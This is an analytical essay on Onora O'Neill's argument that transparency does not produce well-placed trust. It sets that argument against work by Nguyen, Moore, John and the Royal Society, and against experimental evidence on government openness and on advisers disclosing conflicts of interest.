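# Onora O'Neill's critique of transparency as a route to trust

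## Why did O'Neill deny that transparency produces trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002 on the subject of trust. In the lectures, which also appeared as a short book, *A Question of Trust*, she argued briefly that publishing more about institutions does little to make people trust them and may do some harm.

In 2002, many people in Britain were talking about a "crisis of trust". Polls seemed to show that the public no longer believed ministers, doctors, the police or big companies, and politicians, campaigners and academics mostly agreed that the remedy was more accountability and openness. Government set targets for schools, hospitals and universities, ranked them in league tables and tied money to the rankings. Auditing spread from accounts to other kinds of work, which the accounting scholar Michael Power called the "audit explosion". Public bodies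 put their minutes, agendas and annual reports online. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of edited excerpts from the lectures, O'Neill remarked dryly that if free information were the key to trust, the country must be well on its way to becoming more trusting.

O'Neill's argument relies on several terms, some of which she defined more sharply later. To trust people is to rely on their words or undertakings without a guarantee; anyone who has proof has no need of trust. People are trustworthy when they are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill mentions a teacher she would trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) defines transparency as only putting content in the public domain, whether or not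 anybody can use it. In 2002 she used the word more loosely, alongside "openness", but the argument fits the narrow sense. Secrecy is keeping information from others. Deception is intentionally misleading them, so a passer-by who sends a stranger the wrong way by honest mistake is not deceiving anyone.

On these definitions, more trust is a poor aim. Bernie Madoff took billions of dollars over almost two decades from hundreds of investors who trusted him too much. O'Neill's aim is well-placed trust, which people give to the trustworthy and refuse to the untrustworthy. Transparency should therefore be judged by whether it helps people tell the two apart, not by whether it increases trust overall.

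### The argument of the fourth lecture

The fourth lecture starts with relationships in which people trust each other a great deal but disclose little. Close relatives do not tell each other everything about their finances or love lives, and they tell outsiders even less. Patients told their doctors medically relevant things in confidence, and the doctors did not pass them on. Trust can evidently coexist with secrecy. O'Neill argues that deception ruins trust, because deceivers mean to distort other people's plans and excuse themselves from duties they count on everyone else to keep. Transparency removes secrecy but is badly suited to stopping deception, because liars can publish information as easily as anyone else.

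The doctors are a weaker example than the families. Alfred Moore's *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018) cites a 1961 survey in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* suggesting that 90 per cent of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. A patient of that period might have trusted a doctor completely, and the doctor might have kept every confidence, while the patient knew nothing of the tumour. O'Neill allows that some kinds of secrecy support deception, and this looks like one of them. Such cases show that trust can exist without openness, but not that the trust is well placed, which by her own account is what matters.

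The step from secrecy to deception has two further gaps. First, O'Neill says that transparency does nothing to reduce deception unless somebody has already deceived. Read literally, this leaves out deterrence, because officials who expect strangers to read the accounts have a reason not to falsify them. She later gave some ground, granting in the 2017 briefing with Bardrick that transparency creates certain incentives to meet expected standards. Second, two-thirds of her own definition of trustworthiness concerns competence and reliability. Even if deception is the worst enemy of trust, patients choosing a surgeon need to know about more than honesty, and published results might expose a clumsy surgeon who never told a lie.

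O'Neill also argues that transparency can release a flood of unsorted information, with misinformation mixed in, which only confuses people until someone sorts and assesses it. Few readers can do that alone, so they rely on auditors, journalists or regulators. If they do not already trust these intermediaries, the extra information does not help them. Transparency therefore cannot create trust from nothing. It may still extend existing trust, because people who have confidence in an auditor benefit when the auditor can see the books. O'Neill would probably accept this, since she holds that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer and that checking always ends in trust.

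Publication also changes what people write. O'Neill says that those who know all their words will become public "may massage the truth". In her examples, official reports play down sensitive matters, and head teachers and employers write bland, uninformative references. Berel Dov Lerner's review of the book, *A Question of Trust*, makes a stronger claim, "ask enough questions, and you can turn anyone into a liar". O'Neill writes only that transparency "can encourage" dishonesty, although the book adds that demands for universal transparency are likely to encourage evasions and half-truths. She offers no measurements, but the example of references is still persuasive. A head teacher can warn in a confidential letter that a candidate often arrives late, but most would leave this out of a public one.

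What she calls the "deeper and more systematic" reason has to do with authorship. To judge whether a claim is a lie, people need to know who made it. But copied information gets reformatted, embroidered and spun until nobody can tell who asserted it in the first place, and then there is no one to question. Her model here is Socrates, who argued with people in the streets of Athens and wrote nothing, because he did not want his words to travel beyond the reach of questions and correction. (Plato published the conversations anyway, "to our benefit", as she admits.)

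This describes well how rumours spread, but it is less clearly an objection to transparency. When a hospital publishes its annual report, readers know whose report it is. The source gets lost later, when other people take a figure from the report and pass it around. Transparency supplies the figure but doesn't cause the loss of its source, and a duty to publish under a responsible person's name would make authors easier to find. O'Neill's complaint here is about the circulation of information in general, of which official disclosure is one part.

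By the same reasoning, O'Neill argues that people place or refuse trust well when they can trace particular claims and undertakings to particular sources and run some checks on those sources' honesty and reliability. Some checks are easy, such as testing a weather forecast by waiting a day. Others are hard, and O'Neill gives the example of a parent deciding about a vaccine. Reading a second newspaper adds nothing if it copied the first. Trust can also reach beyond people who can meet and talk. Informed consent, in which someone accepts a mortgage or an operation after hearing what it involves, extends it to strangers, provided that those who consent can check what they hear. O'Neill later explained what makes information checkable in this way in terms of accessibility, intelligibility and assessability.

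### Did trust fall?

In the fourth lecture, O'Neill says that "trust seemingly has receded as transparency has advanced", which fits poorly with the rest of the series. A few lines later she drops the "seemingly" and says that public distrust grew in the same years that institutions pursued openness. In *New cynics will never flourish*, a review of the book, Mary Warnock (2002) repeats the claim as fact.

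But O'Neill had argued in her first lecture that nobody knows whether trust has fallen. Pollsters ask whether people trust doctors or teachers in general, so respondents have to ignore the distinctions they would normally make. People also often act in ways that contradict their answers. They drink the tap water, call the police when trouble threatens and get cross when the hospital postpones their operation. She concluded that there was good evidence that people *say* they trust less, but no very good evidence that they actually do. If so, she cannot use a fall in trust as evidence against transparency.

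Warnock drew a gloomier conclusion from the same behaviour. She wrote that people trust professionals "perforce", since anyone with appendicitis has to go to a surgeon, and that doing so while only half believing that professionals deserve trust is uneasy and in the end destructive of a good society. Her "perforce" also points to a difficulty O'Neill had raised in the first lecture: people without a choice may rely on institutions they do not really trust. O'Neill replies that people's choices are informative when they can opt out: those who really mistrust tap water buy bottled water or boil it, and few people give up conventional medicine. Otherwise, she says, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. That answer is fair, but it leaves her with no good evidence either way about the police or the courts, and so with no trend that transparency could have caused.

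Her later work mostly remains sceptical that trust has declined. In the talk, O'Neill says that polls taken over twenty years show the same groups at the bottom (journalists and politicians) and the same near the top (judges and nurses). In her essay *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she asks whether the evidence of decline is misleading. Admirers still tend to remember her as saying nearly the opposite of what she argues in the first lecture. A column in The National (July 2026), for example, credited her with predicting "our loss of trust in institutions".

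O'Neill proposes to judge accountability "by the standards that it proposes", and transparency can be judged the same way. The people who prescribed it also took polls on trust seriously, and by that measure trust was no better after years of openness. This is a fair point against them, but it doesn't show what effect transparency had, since reported trust might have fallen further without it.

Most of O'Neill's argument does not depend on the historical claim. Regardless of poll results, secrecy differs from deception, and people need someone they already trust to sort the information and a way to trace a claim to someone who can answer for it. The point about massaged truth needs different evidence, namely comparisons of what people write for the public with what they write in confidence. Without the historical claim, O'Neill still has a strong case that transparency is not enough for well-placed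 trust. Her bolder suggestion, that transparency on balance damages trust, rests on effects that she says may happen, and she does not show how often they do.

### Experts who will not lie

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), took up the passage about massaged truth and argued that O'Neill had understated the damage. He focuses on the kind of transparency that requires experts to explain themselves to the general public. Many of an expert's real reasons are unavailable to outsiders, because some take training to assess and others are hard even for the expert to put into words. An experienced paediatrician, for example, can see at a glance that a baby is ailing from its skin tone, movement and eye contact together. Experts who must give reasons that anyone can follow are therefore under pressure to offer reasons other than their real ones.

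How experts respond to transparency depends on how closely outsiders can check their work. Under loose oversight, doctors can treat patients as they judge best and write an acceptable reason on the form. This is O'Neill's case, which Nguyen calls Deception, and the patients still get good care even though the record is false. Experts who are unwilling to lie, or whose overseers have independent data, don't have this option. They may restrict themselves to actions that outsiders will accept (Limitation), or begin to choose by the outsiders' criteria (Guidance). Their records are then accurate, but their work gets worse. When critics in the US Congress attacked the National Endowment for the Arts, they pointed to the poor box-office returns of plays it had funded. The endowment could not falsify ticket sales, and defending the plays on artistic merit would have required Congress to trust the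 judgment it suspected.

Nguyen's best-known case is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, it rated them mainly on overhead, the share of donations a charity spends on running itself. Low overhead looks like thrift, and Nguyen admits to using the ratings for years. Charities competed for better scores, and so for donations, by cutting staff and administration. Past a certain point, the cuts left them without enough people or the specialists they needed, and their work suffered. Donors could see how much each charity spent on itself but could learn little from that about how much good it did.

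Charity Navigator is a good case, though it does not quite fit the theory. Nguyen explains in a couple of sentences why a charity needs decent overhead, and any donor can follow the explanation. But the donors had little time and a number that seemed to settle the matter. Nguyen calls this the "information pipeline problem", in which overseers with many things to oversee fall back on simple measures even when they could understand better ones. Charity Navigator illustrates that problem better than it illustrates expert knowledge that outsiders cannot grasp. The difference matters in practice because a better measure might help hurried donors, whereas no measure would express what the paediatrician can see.

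Nguyen also says that O'Neill considered only Deception. That is true of the passage he quotes, but her lecture on accountability has many examples of the other effects. Schools pick the examination board with the easier papers, and hospitals concentrate on whichever procedures shorten the waiting list fastest. Both change what they do to suit a published indicator, which is Guidance. Nguyen adds that this can happen without a penalty. O'Neill's schools and hospitals had funding at stake, but Nguyen observes that many academics chase their public citation scores even at universities that ignore them.

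Nguyen still sees a place for transparency. He calls it a form of surveillance, and thinks surveillance is worthwhile despite its drawbacks when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. It also does little harm where outsiders can recognise a good result for themselves, as they can with a bridge that stays up. Transparency can also help when experts lack part of the expertise their task requires, as with COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and produces sentencing recommendations. Its builders had to choose between conceptions of fairness, a subject on which machine-learning specialists have no special authority. For ordinary expert work he prefers transparency as an "occasional intervention", with other experts doing most of the routine checking. He concedes that the public must then trust the checkers, which is the regress that O'Neill said has no complete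 answer.

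## What must information be like for people to judge it?

O'Neill's alternative to transparency is communication, which needs an audience. A ministry that posts a spreadsheet on its website has been fully transparent, in her narrow sense, even if nobody opens the file. It has communicated only when somebody can follow the figures and form a view of them. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, O'Neill suggests that transparency may fail to improve trust because it sets a "one-sided" standard, which binds the people who publish without taking account of those who might read.

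O'Neill grants in the same paper that transparency is "an effective antidote to secrecy", and when officials are withholding a document, publishing it clearly solves the problem. In her part of the 2017 briefing she wrote with Bardrick, she says the incentives that transparency creates are not enough, because the content is too often inaccessible to "those with less time or knowledge". She calls for "actual communication" instead.

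Transparency can deter misconduct with a much smaller audience than O'Neill has in mind, since even one journalist can worry an official who falsifies expense claims. But that journalist still has to be able to find the accounts, understand them and check them.

### Consent as an exchange

O'Neill worked the idea out most fully for medicine, with the philosopher Neil Manson. In *Information and communication*, a chapter of their book on informed consent, Manson and O'Neill (2007) trace much of the trouble with consent to a metaphor. People talk about information as stuff that a doctor possesses and conveys to a patient. Anyone who thinks this way will suppose that a doctor who has handed over all the information has done the job, and will respond to complaints by lengthening the consent form. But informing is something one person does with another, and it can fail as other actions can. A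 surgeon can disclose every known complication without informing the patient, if the patient is too frightened to listen.

The next chapter, *Informing and communicating*, replaces this "conduit/container" model with an "agency model", which takes account of who is telling whom and why. Manson and O'Neill then treat consent as a waiver. The patient sets aside, for one purpose, a claim she would otherwise hold, such as the claim that nobody may cut her open. She needs to understand what she is waiving and what is likely to follow. That is a limited amount of information, whereas full disclosure has no clear stopping point.

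Consent is a favourable case, though, because the doctor and the patient are usually in the same room, each knows who the other is, and the patient can ask what a word means. A government department reporting to millions of strangers has none of these advantages. The medical argument is good evidence that the quantity of information is the wrong measure, but it gives the department little guidance on how to do better.

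### The four tests

O'Neill's tests are also meant for strangers. An early version, in a lecture to the British Academy's centenary conference printed as *Freedom of the press cannot be unrestricted*, had only two. Communicators must try to be "accessible or intelligible" to their audience, and must make what they say assessable by it. *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on research data from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, adds a fourth test, usable, to accessible, intelligible and assessable, and calls its standard "intelligent openness". O'Neill sat on the working group, and the report cites her 2006 paper for its remark that mere disclosure of data has very little value. *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2021) also treats accessible and intelligible as separate requirements.

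Information is accessible when its intended audience can find and obtain it. This depends on how the information reaches them, and passing it through a long chain of people is unreliable. In *Presuppositions of Communication*, the opening chapter of her 2021 book, O'Neill retells a story from the philosopher Tony Coady about a wartime message that soldiers whispered back from the front line. The message began as a call for reinforcements because the troops were going to advance, but headquarters heard "Send three-and-fourpence, we are going to a dance".

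Information is intelligible when its audience can understand it, which requires a shared language or set of symbols. The Royal Society cites MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer one another's questions, as an example of access without understanding. Anyone may join in, but hardly anyone outside the field can follow the discussion.

Assessable information lets the audience judge the claim, the evidence and the source for themselves. According to the Royal Society, they need to know such things as whether a claim is speculation or rests on evidence, whether the source is competent, who paid for the research and why, and whether anything else might have influenced the people making the claim. This is why medical journals increasingly ask authors to state their interests.

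Data are usable when other people can reuse them, often for purposes the original researchers did not foresee. To do this, they need to know how the researchers collected and treated the data. In May 2011, an unusual strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg, infecting about 4,000 people and killing more than 50. Scientists in China and Hamburg released a draft genome under an open licence, others assembled it within 24 hours, and researchers filed two dozen reports on it within a week. O'Neill lists only three tests and leaves out usability, probably because it matters more for data than for ordinary claims, such as a hospital's promise to shorten its waiting list, which nobody needs to reuse.

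O'Neill uses "assessable" in a weak and a strong sense. She says in the preface to the 2021 book that all communication needs the three features, including fraud and propaganda. In the weak sense, even a swindler's letter has all three, because it must arrive, make sense and look like something a person could weigh up. But she also says that content from a hidden source may be unassessable even when it is easy to obtain and read, and there she must mean that readers cannot tell whether to believe it. Only information that is assessable in this stronger sense helps people place trust well. Even then, as she notes in *Communication and New Technologies*, a later chapter, communication can meet all three requirements and still fall short ethically. A lie can be assessable, though people then have a better chance of catching it.

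### One set of data, two audiences

The Royal Society illustrates the tests with a drug trial. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has precise rules about the data a company must send when it applies to run a trial. A support group for patients whom the drug might help could want the same data, and the Royal Society says, without explaining why, that deciding what to give them is "trickier".

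The regulator gets access easily because the company has to deliver the file. The patients' group first has to learn that the file exists, and may then get only part of it, because removing volunteers' names from their records does not reliably protect their privacy. The file is also intelligible to the regulator's staff, who read toxicology tables as part of their job. The group needs an explanation in ordinary words of the drug's possible benefits and harms for its members, and somebody has to ask the members what they want to know.

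The regulator can assess the data by rerunning the company's analysis and demanding more evidence. The patients cannot, but they can ask who funded the work, whether the company has held back disappointing results, and whether anyone independent has examined it. They also use the information for different decisions. The regulator decides whether the trial may go ahead, while a patient decides whether to volunteer, and a comparison with her present treatment may help her more than the whole file. So the same file might pass every test for the regulator and fail all of them for the patients, because whether a document is intelligible or assessable depends on who is reading it.

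Tailoring information to its readers costs money. The Royal Society says that preparing data for the public takes far more effort than preparing them for fellow specialists, and would reserve that effort for the data that matter most to the public. Its minimum standard for usability is only that other scientists can reuse the data. Tailoring also gives power to whoever writes the short version, since a company could produce a clear, accurate leaflet that omits a medicine's worst side effect.

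O'Neill proposes a partial remedy in a 2003 paper on consent, quoted in *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer*. Patients should get "extendable information", a first layer with easy access to more specific ones, and should be able to judge for themselves that nobody is deceiving them. A leaflet that points to the full results is harder to slant, because a suspicious reader, or her doctor, can check them.

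The article that quotes O'Neill argues that practitioners of alternative medicine, even sincere ones, cannot give patients information they can judge. On its account, people judge a new claim by how well it fits what they already believe, and the claims of alternative medicine clash with their most basic beliefs. This argument seems a little hasty, since a patient who notices that a remedy contradicts everything else she knows has judged it rather well. She cannot judge it if she misses the contradiction, and explaining more of the same theory will not help her.

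### Hidden sources and chosen audiences

In her writing on digital communication, O'Neill adds that the tests can conflict. Digital networks have hugely increased access, but often in ways that make claims harder to assess. A message in plain English may reach millions of people who cannot tell who sent it, and so cannot judge whether the sender is competent, honest or in somebody's pay.

Targeting makes this worse. O'Neill describes senders who choose content to persuade or mislead particular people while staying unidentifiable. Although she doesn't spell it out, this seems to harm judgment partly by keeping claims from people who could answer them. A party's opponents can see its poster and respond, but if the party pays to show a claim only to nervous pensioners in one town, the people best placed to contradict it may never come across it.

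O'Neill does not think that the technology makes any of this inevitable. In an essay on online communication (2017), she points out that people eventually met Socrates's worry about writing by developing practices of attribution and commentary that made it reliable. Printing became reliable once the law had settled what authors, printers and publishers were each responsible for. Online communication still lacks such practices, and ratings can only occasionally replace them. In a note to her lecture *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill accepts that consumer rankings help people place trust, but only if the respondents are a representative sample and the product is standardised, which might be true for kettles but not for surgeons.

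Her first step towards reform is to end anonymity for those with the power to control or fund digital communication, such as politicians and companies that buy targeted advertisements. Aytac (2023), in *Rethinking the ethics of digital communication*, a review of the book, objects that everyone already knows which technology companies sell the targeting, and that their unaccountable power is the deeper problem. That may be right about power, but a voter looking at an advertisement needs to know who paid for it, and the name of the platform won't tell her. Aytac also worries about people who need anonymity even in liberal democracies, such as queer people facing hostility or employees with intrusive bosses. O'Neill's restriction to the powerful should spare most of them, provided that lawmakers keep to it. (The book covers only communication between human beings and expressly leaves artificial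 intelligence aside.)

### When the audience cannot assess the evidence

Even when the source is known, the funding declared and the summary clear, most people cannot tell whether a trial was well designed or a climate model is sound. The Royal Society concedes this in a footnote to its definition of assessable: "Only an expert is really likely to be able to make this judgement." Everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review, the checking of research by other specialists. This reliance fits poorly with the Society's motto, which means "take nobody's word for it". It is also a problem for O'Neill, because if the public can assess evidence only by trusting reviewers, her test seems to presuppose the well-placed trust that it was supposed to make possible.

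The concession is slightly too strong, because the Royal Society itself mentions amateurs without formal training who have exposed important errors in published science. But they are few, and the work takes more time than most people have.

O'Neill first proposed what she calls intelligent accountability in the Reith Lectures. She thinks professionals and institutions should give an account of their work, including failures, to independent judges who have the time and experience to assess it and who then report to the public. The account should be in terms that suit the work, rather than the kind of indicators that schools and hospitals had learned to target. The 2017 briefing adds that institutions need a culture in which their own staff check and challenge one another, and warns that too much regulation creates cultures of mere compliance.

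This partly answers the objection. The public still has to trust somebody, as O'Neill has always said, but it has an easier question to answer. Someone who could never evaluate a drug trial may be able to find out who appoints the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they have ever reached a conclusion that the people paying them disliked. The Royal Society similarly says that most citizens have to rely on what they can judge of scientific practice and standards, because they cannot judge the evidence directly.

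But judges with plenty of time and experience can share the faults of the people they judge. A panel of experienced American doctors in 1961 would hardly have censured a colleague for hiding a cancer diagnosis, since most of them would have done the same. The remedy is to appoint some judges from outside the profession, who will generally know less about the work. Intelligent accountability also does little to reassure people who distrust an entire field, since they will distrust its judges too.

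### The leaked climate emails

Climate science has faced that kind of suspicion. In 2009, shortly before a major climate summit, emails between climate scientists, taken from the University of East Anglia, became public. One scientist wrote of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". Among scientists, a trick can be a clever technique, but many outsiders took the phrase as a confession. Eight investigations followed, and Moore says that on closer inspection the emails revealed nothing like fraud.

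In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John used climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or even honest. On Moore's account of the argument, people who accept a scientific claim think that they should believe what meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for this claim to have met them. Climate sceptics mostly accept the first idea but reject the second. They judge the institutions by a "folk philosophy of science", an idealised picture that real research never matches, so seeing how scientists work can make them distrust sound research.

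John concludes that scientists may "well-lead" the public, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it. They may gloss over complications and mask uncertainties if this brings people to the best-supported beliefs. But he rules out "wishful speaking", which is roughly saying something because one would like others to accept it rather than because the evidence supports it.

The Royal Society had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same affair. It blamed researchers who ignored repeated requests for their data until the people asking had to use freedom of information law. O'Neill can accept part of each view. The emails were accessible and in ordinary English, but outsiders lacked the context to understand or assess them, so John is right that this kind of exposure can cause misplaced distrust. Well-leading, however, is deception by her definition, because the speaker intends to give a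 false impression of how certain or tidy the science is. It also removes one of the few signs lay people can use to tell good experts from charlatans, because charlatans have no doubts and experts who hide theirs sound the same. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as paternalistic.

Moore's main complaint is the practical one that well-leading works only while the audience doesn't know about it, and only on people who already trust the speaker. It therefore can't help in the case John started from, where the public was already suspicious and somebody had leaked the emails.

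The public also cannot wait for results before judging a long-range forecast. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argued that investors do better to judge fund managers by their yearly returns than to make them explain their strategy. Investors can check those returns every year, but by the time anyone can check a forecast of sea levels a century from now, it will be too late to act on it.

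Moore would rather make use of distrust. Suspicion leads people to demand scrutiny, which leads to safeguards that make experts behave better. Outsiders may even improve the science, as AIDS activists did when they challenged the way researchers ran clinical trials. They did this without rejecting medicine, and learned enough of it to argue about what a good trial would be. Most people will never do that, but they can rely on "trust proxies", such as a campaign group, a parliamentary inquiry or a panel of randomly chosen citizens, to investigate on their behalf.

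Relying on trust proxies is close to intelligent accountability, except that the public chooses its own judges and need not choose experts. That helps when members of a profession share a bad habit, or when people would reject any judge the profession put forward. Moore admits that it adds a layer of intermediaries, whom lay people must still judge. People can also choose their proxies badly. The AIDS activists were knowledgeable and cared about patients' interests, but some people's trust proxy was a newspaper that printed "hide the decline" without explaining it.

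## What have experiments on disclosure found?

O'Neill's claim is about whether people trust the right parties, but most experiments on disclosure measure only how much people trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), for example, readers rate whether the author of a post knows the topic, thought about the readers and "seems honest and genuine". These ratings record readers' impressions, so a high score might mean either that readers judged the author accurately or that a dishonest author deceived them.

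If an incompetent ministry publishes its results and people trust it less, a survey would record a loss of trust, but O'Neill would count the change as an improvement. This difference affects how to read almost every result below. To test her claim, researchers need to know independently who deserves trust, then check whether disclosure leads people to trust those parties more and the others less. Laboratory games with money at stake come closest to this test, because the experimenters know who deserves trust.

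### Governments that publish more

*The effect of transparency in trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) compared university students in the Netherlands and South Korea. It lists O'Neill among the pessimists, who expect openness to cause uncertainty and confusion. The Dutch students read web pages about a municipality's policy on air pollution, and the Koreans read about their central government's policy on identity theft. In each country, one experiment gave a full account of how officials had reached a decision, another described the good and bad sides of a policy, and another reported good results to some students and bad results to others. Control groups saw no web pages. Everyone then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty from one to five.

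These were the average ratings for competence. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| What the students read | Dutch control | Dutch readers | Korean control | Korean readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account of a decision | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 1.73* |
| Good and bad sides of a policy | 3.22 | 3.02 | 2.37 | 1.97* |
| Good results | 3.15 | 3.23 | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 1.87* |

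Openness never significantly raised the competence rating above the control group's, and in South Korea it often lowered it a lot. Honesty ratings did not change significantly in either country. This is consistent with O'Neill's argument that removing secrecy does little to show whether somebody is lying.

The groups were small, though, with between 46 and 124 students per experiment in each country, and only 14 Koreans read the good results. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that Koreans, who on average accept hierarchy more readily, had thought of their government as all-knowing and were disappointed. That may be right, but the experiments in the two countries also covered different policies and levels of government, and people in one country were more used to critical news about officials.

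The results in the last two rows look better for transparency than the paper's gloomy conclusion suggests. Koreans who read that a policy was failing rated the government more than a point lower, while those who read that it was working did not. If the reports were accurate, people who place trust well should respond in roughly this way. The first row is less reassuring, because a full account of how officials reached a decision is not in itself bad news.

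Pooled results are a little more favourable to transparency. In *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, Wang and Guan (2023) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that transparency raised trust in government slightly, with an average effect of 0.13. The effect was less favourable when people got the information by computer and when it concerned how officials made decisions, as it did for the first group of Korean students.

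Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, found that observational studies often report a positive relationship between transparency and trust, while experiments give more ambiguous results. Many surveys ask the same people how open their government is and how much they trust it. People who like the government tend to rate it well on both, which produces a correlation even if openness has no effect on trust.

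Overall, this evidence supports O'Neill's claim that publishing more does little to increase trust, but not her bolder suggestion that transparency damages trust on balance.

*Bridging the Trust Gap through Proactive Transparency* (Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment at a Turkish university during the COVID-19 pandemic. Good news made the authority seem more trustworthy, but it also made the information seem less impartial, which in turn lowered trust. Bad news did the opposite. So readers were thinking about the source's motives as well as the content, as O'Neill hopes people will, but they could only guess at those motives.

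O'Neill argued that people need intermediaries whom they already trust. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, fits this fairly well, since information about public services tended to have stronger effects when it came from a third party. But just knowing that outsiders can check does not seem to reassure people. In *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020), Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin made some Americans aware of their rights under freedom of information law, and their trust in government agencies stayed the same or fell slightly.

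The results for conduct are more awkward for O'Neill, who gave deterrence little weight in 2002. Chen and Ganapati (2018), in *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?*, pooled 56 studies and found that transparency reduces corruption slightly. Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017) reviewed the field and similarly concluded that transparency helps with corruption, financial management and public participation, but less with trust. In a later version of their analysis, *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?* (2023), Chen and Ganapati found a larger effect on subjective measures of corruption than on objective ones. This somewhat favours O'Neill, because if people think that corruption has fallen further than it has, some of their new confidence is misplaced.

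### Advisers who declare an interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) presents the best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students played either estimators or advisers. The estimators saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed their value, and earned more for more accurate guesses. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value.

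Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the conflicted advisers' reports included a note in large bold type disclosing the conflict to the estimator.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, since people generally underestimated the coins. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. To measure how far advisers exaggerated, the experimenters also had them write down private estimates and paid them according to the accuracy of those estimates. On average, advisers added $3.32 to their own estimate when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 when it was disclosed.

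The estimators discounted the advice a little more after the warning, but not significantly more, and not enough to make up the difference. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect the audience to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less obliged to hold back because the audience has had fair warning. The researchers call this second effect "moral licensing".

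Cain points out a flaw in using the coin jars. Because almost everyone underestimated them, an estimator who sensibly marked down inflated advice could end up further from the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, instead used local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394.

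*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported the research on houses, and the psychologist Sunita Sah repeated its main study in 2019. Her advisers also exaggerated more after disclosure. Like the original, her replication found little sign that disclosure changed the estimates of the people being advised or their accuracy, although the two studies together suggest that it left those people with less money. It is therefore fairly well established that disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate more, but less certain how it affects the people they advise.

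These experiments support O'Neill's suspicion that openness can make people less truthful, though for a different reason. Her head teachers write less truthfully because strangers will read it, while Cain's advisers gave more biased advice once their audience had been told about their conflict of interest.

But the results are also a problem for her alternative. A source's interests are among the things people are supposed to need to know to assess a claim, and the estimators here were shown them in bold type. Another experiment, by Cain and Moore, shows the problem more clearly. As Cain's thesis describes, they asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50 per cent too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly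 influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. People who know that a source is biased still do not know how large a correction to make, and they find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it.

In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) also found that people who learned of an adviser's interest could trust the advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. Someone measuring trust by questionnaire would count this as a success, since people became suspicious of suspect advice, but O'Neill, for whom trusting means relying, would look at whether they followed it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, add that patients may not want to seem distrustful of their doctor, and that the pressure eases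 when people can decline privately.

Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. Cain and Banker report that Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience got feedback, and that Church and Kuang found less bias when the audience could punish bad advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce or increase bias because it reminds advisers of the norms they think apply. It reduces bias where advisers believe clients come first and increases it where they believe everyone looks after themselves.

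Cain and Banker think these results make disclosure look more effective than it is. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying, and the feedback often exposed the lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who lied paid a penalty whenever the client asked for one. Real patients rarely get proof that a doctor lied, because a doctor who overprescribes a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it. Cain is defending his own earlier experiments, but the objection is good, and Church and Kuang conceded much of it.

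The disagreement between these experiments is more useful for assessing O'Neill's critique than either side's conclusion. Disclosure improved advice when the audience could discover that the advice was false and punish the adviser, and made it worse when the adviser could plausibly deny wrongdoing. This is close to her view that information helps people who have some means of checking it. Much bias is sincere, though, which fits her critique less well. A doctor who believes in the sponsor's drug deceives nobody, so her argument about deception does not cover him.

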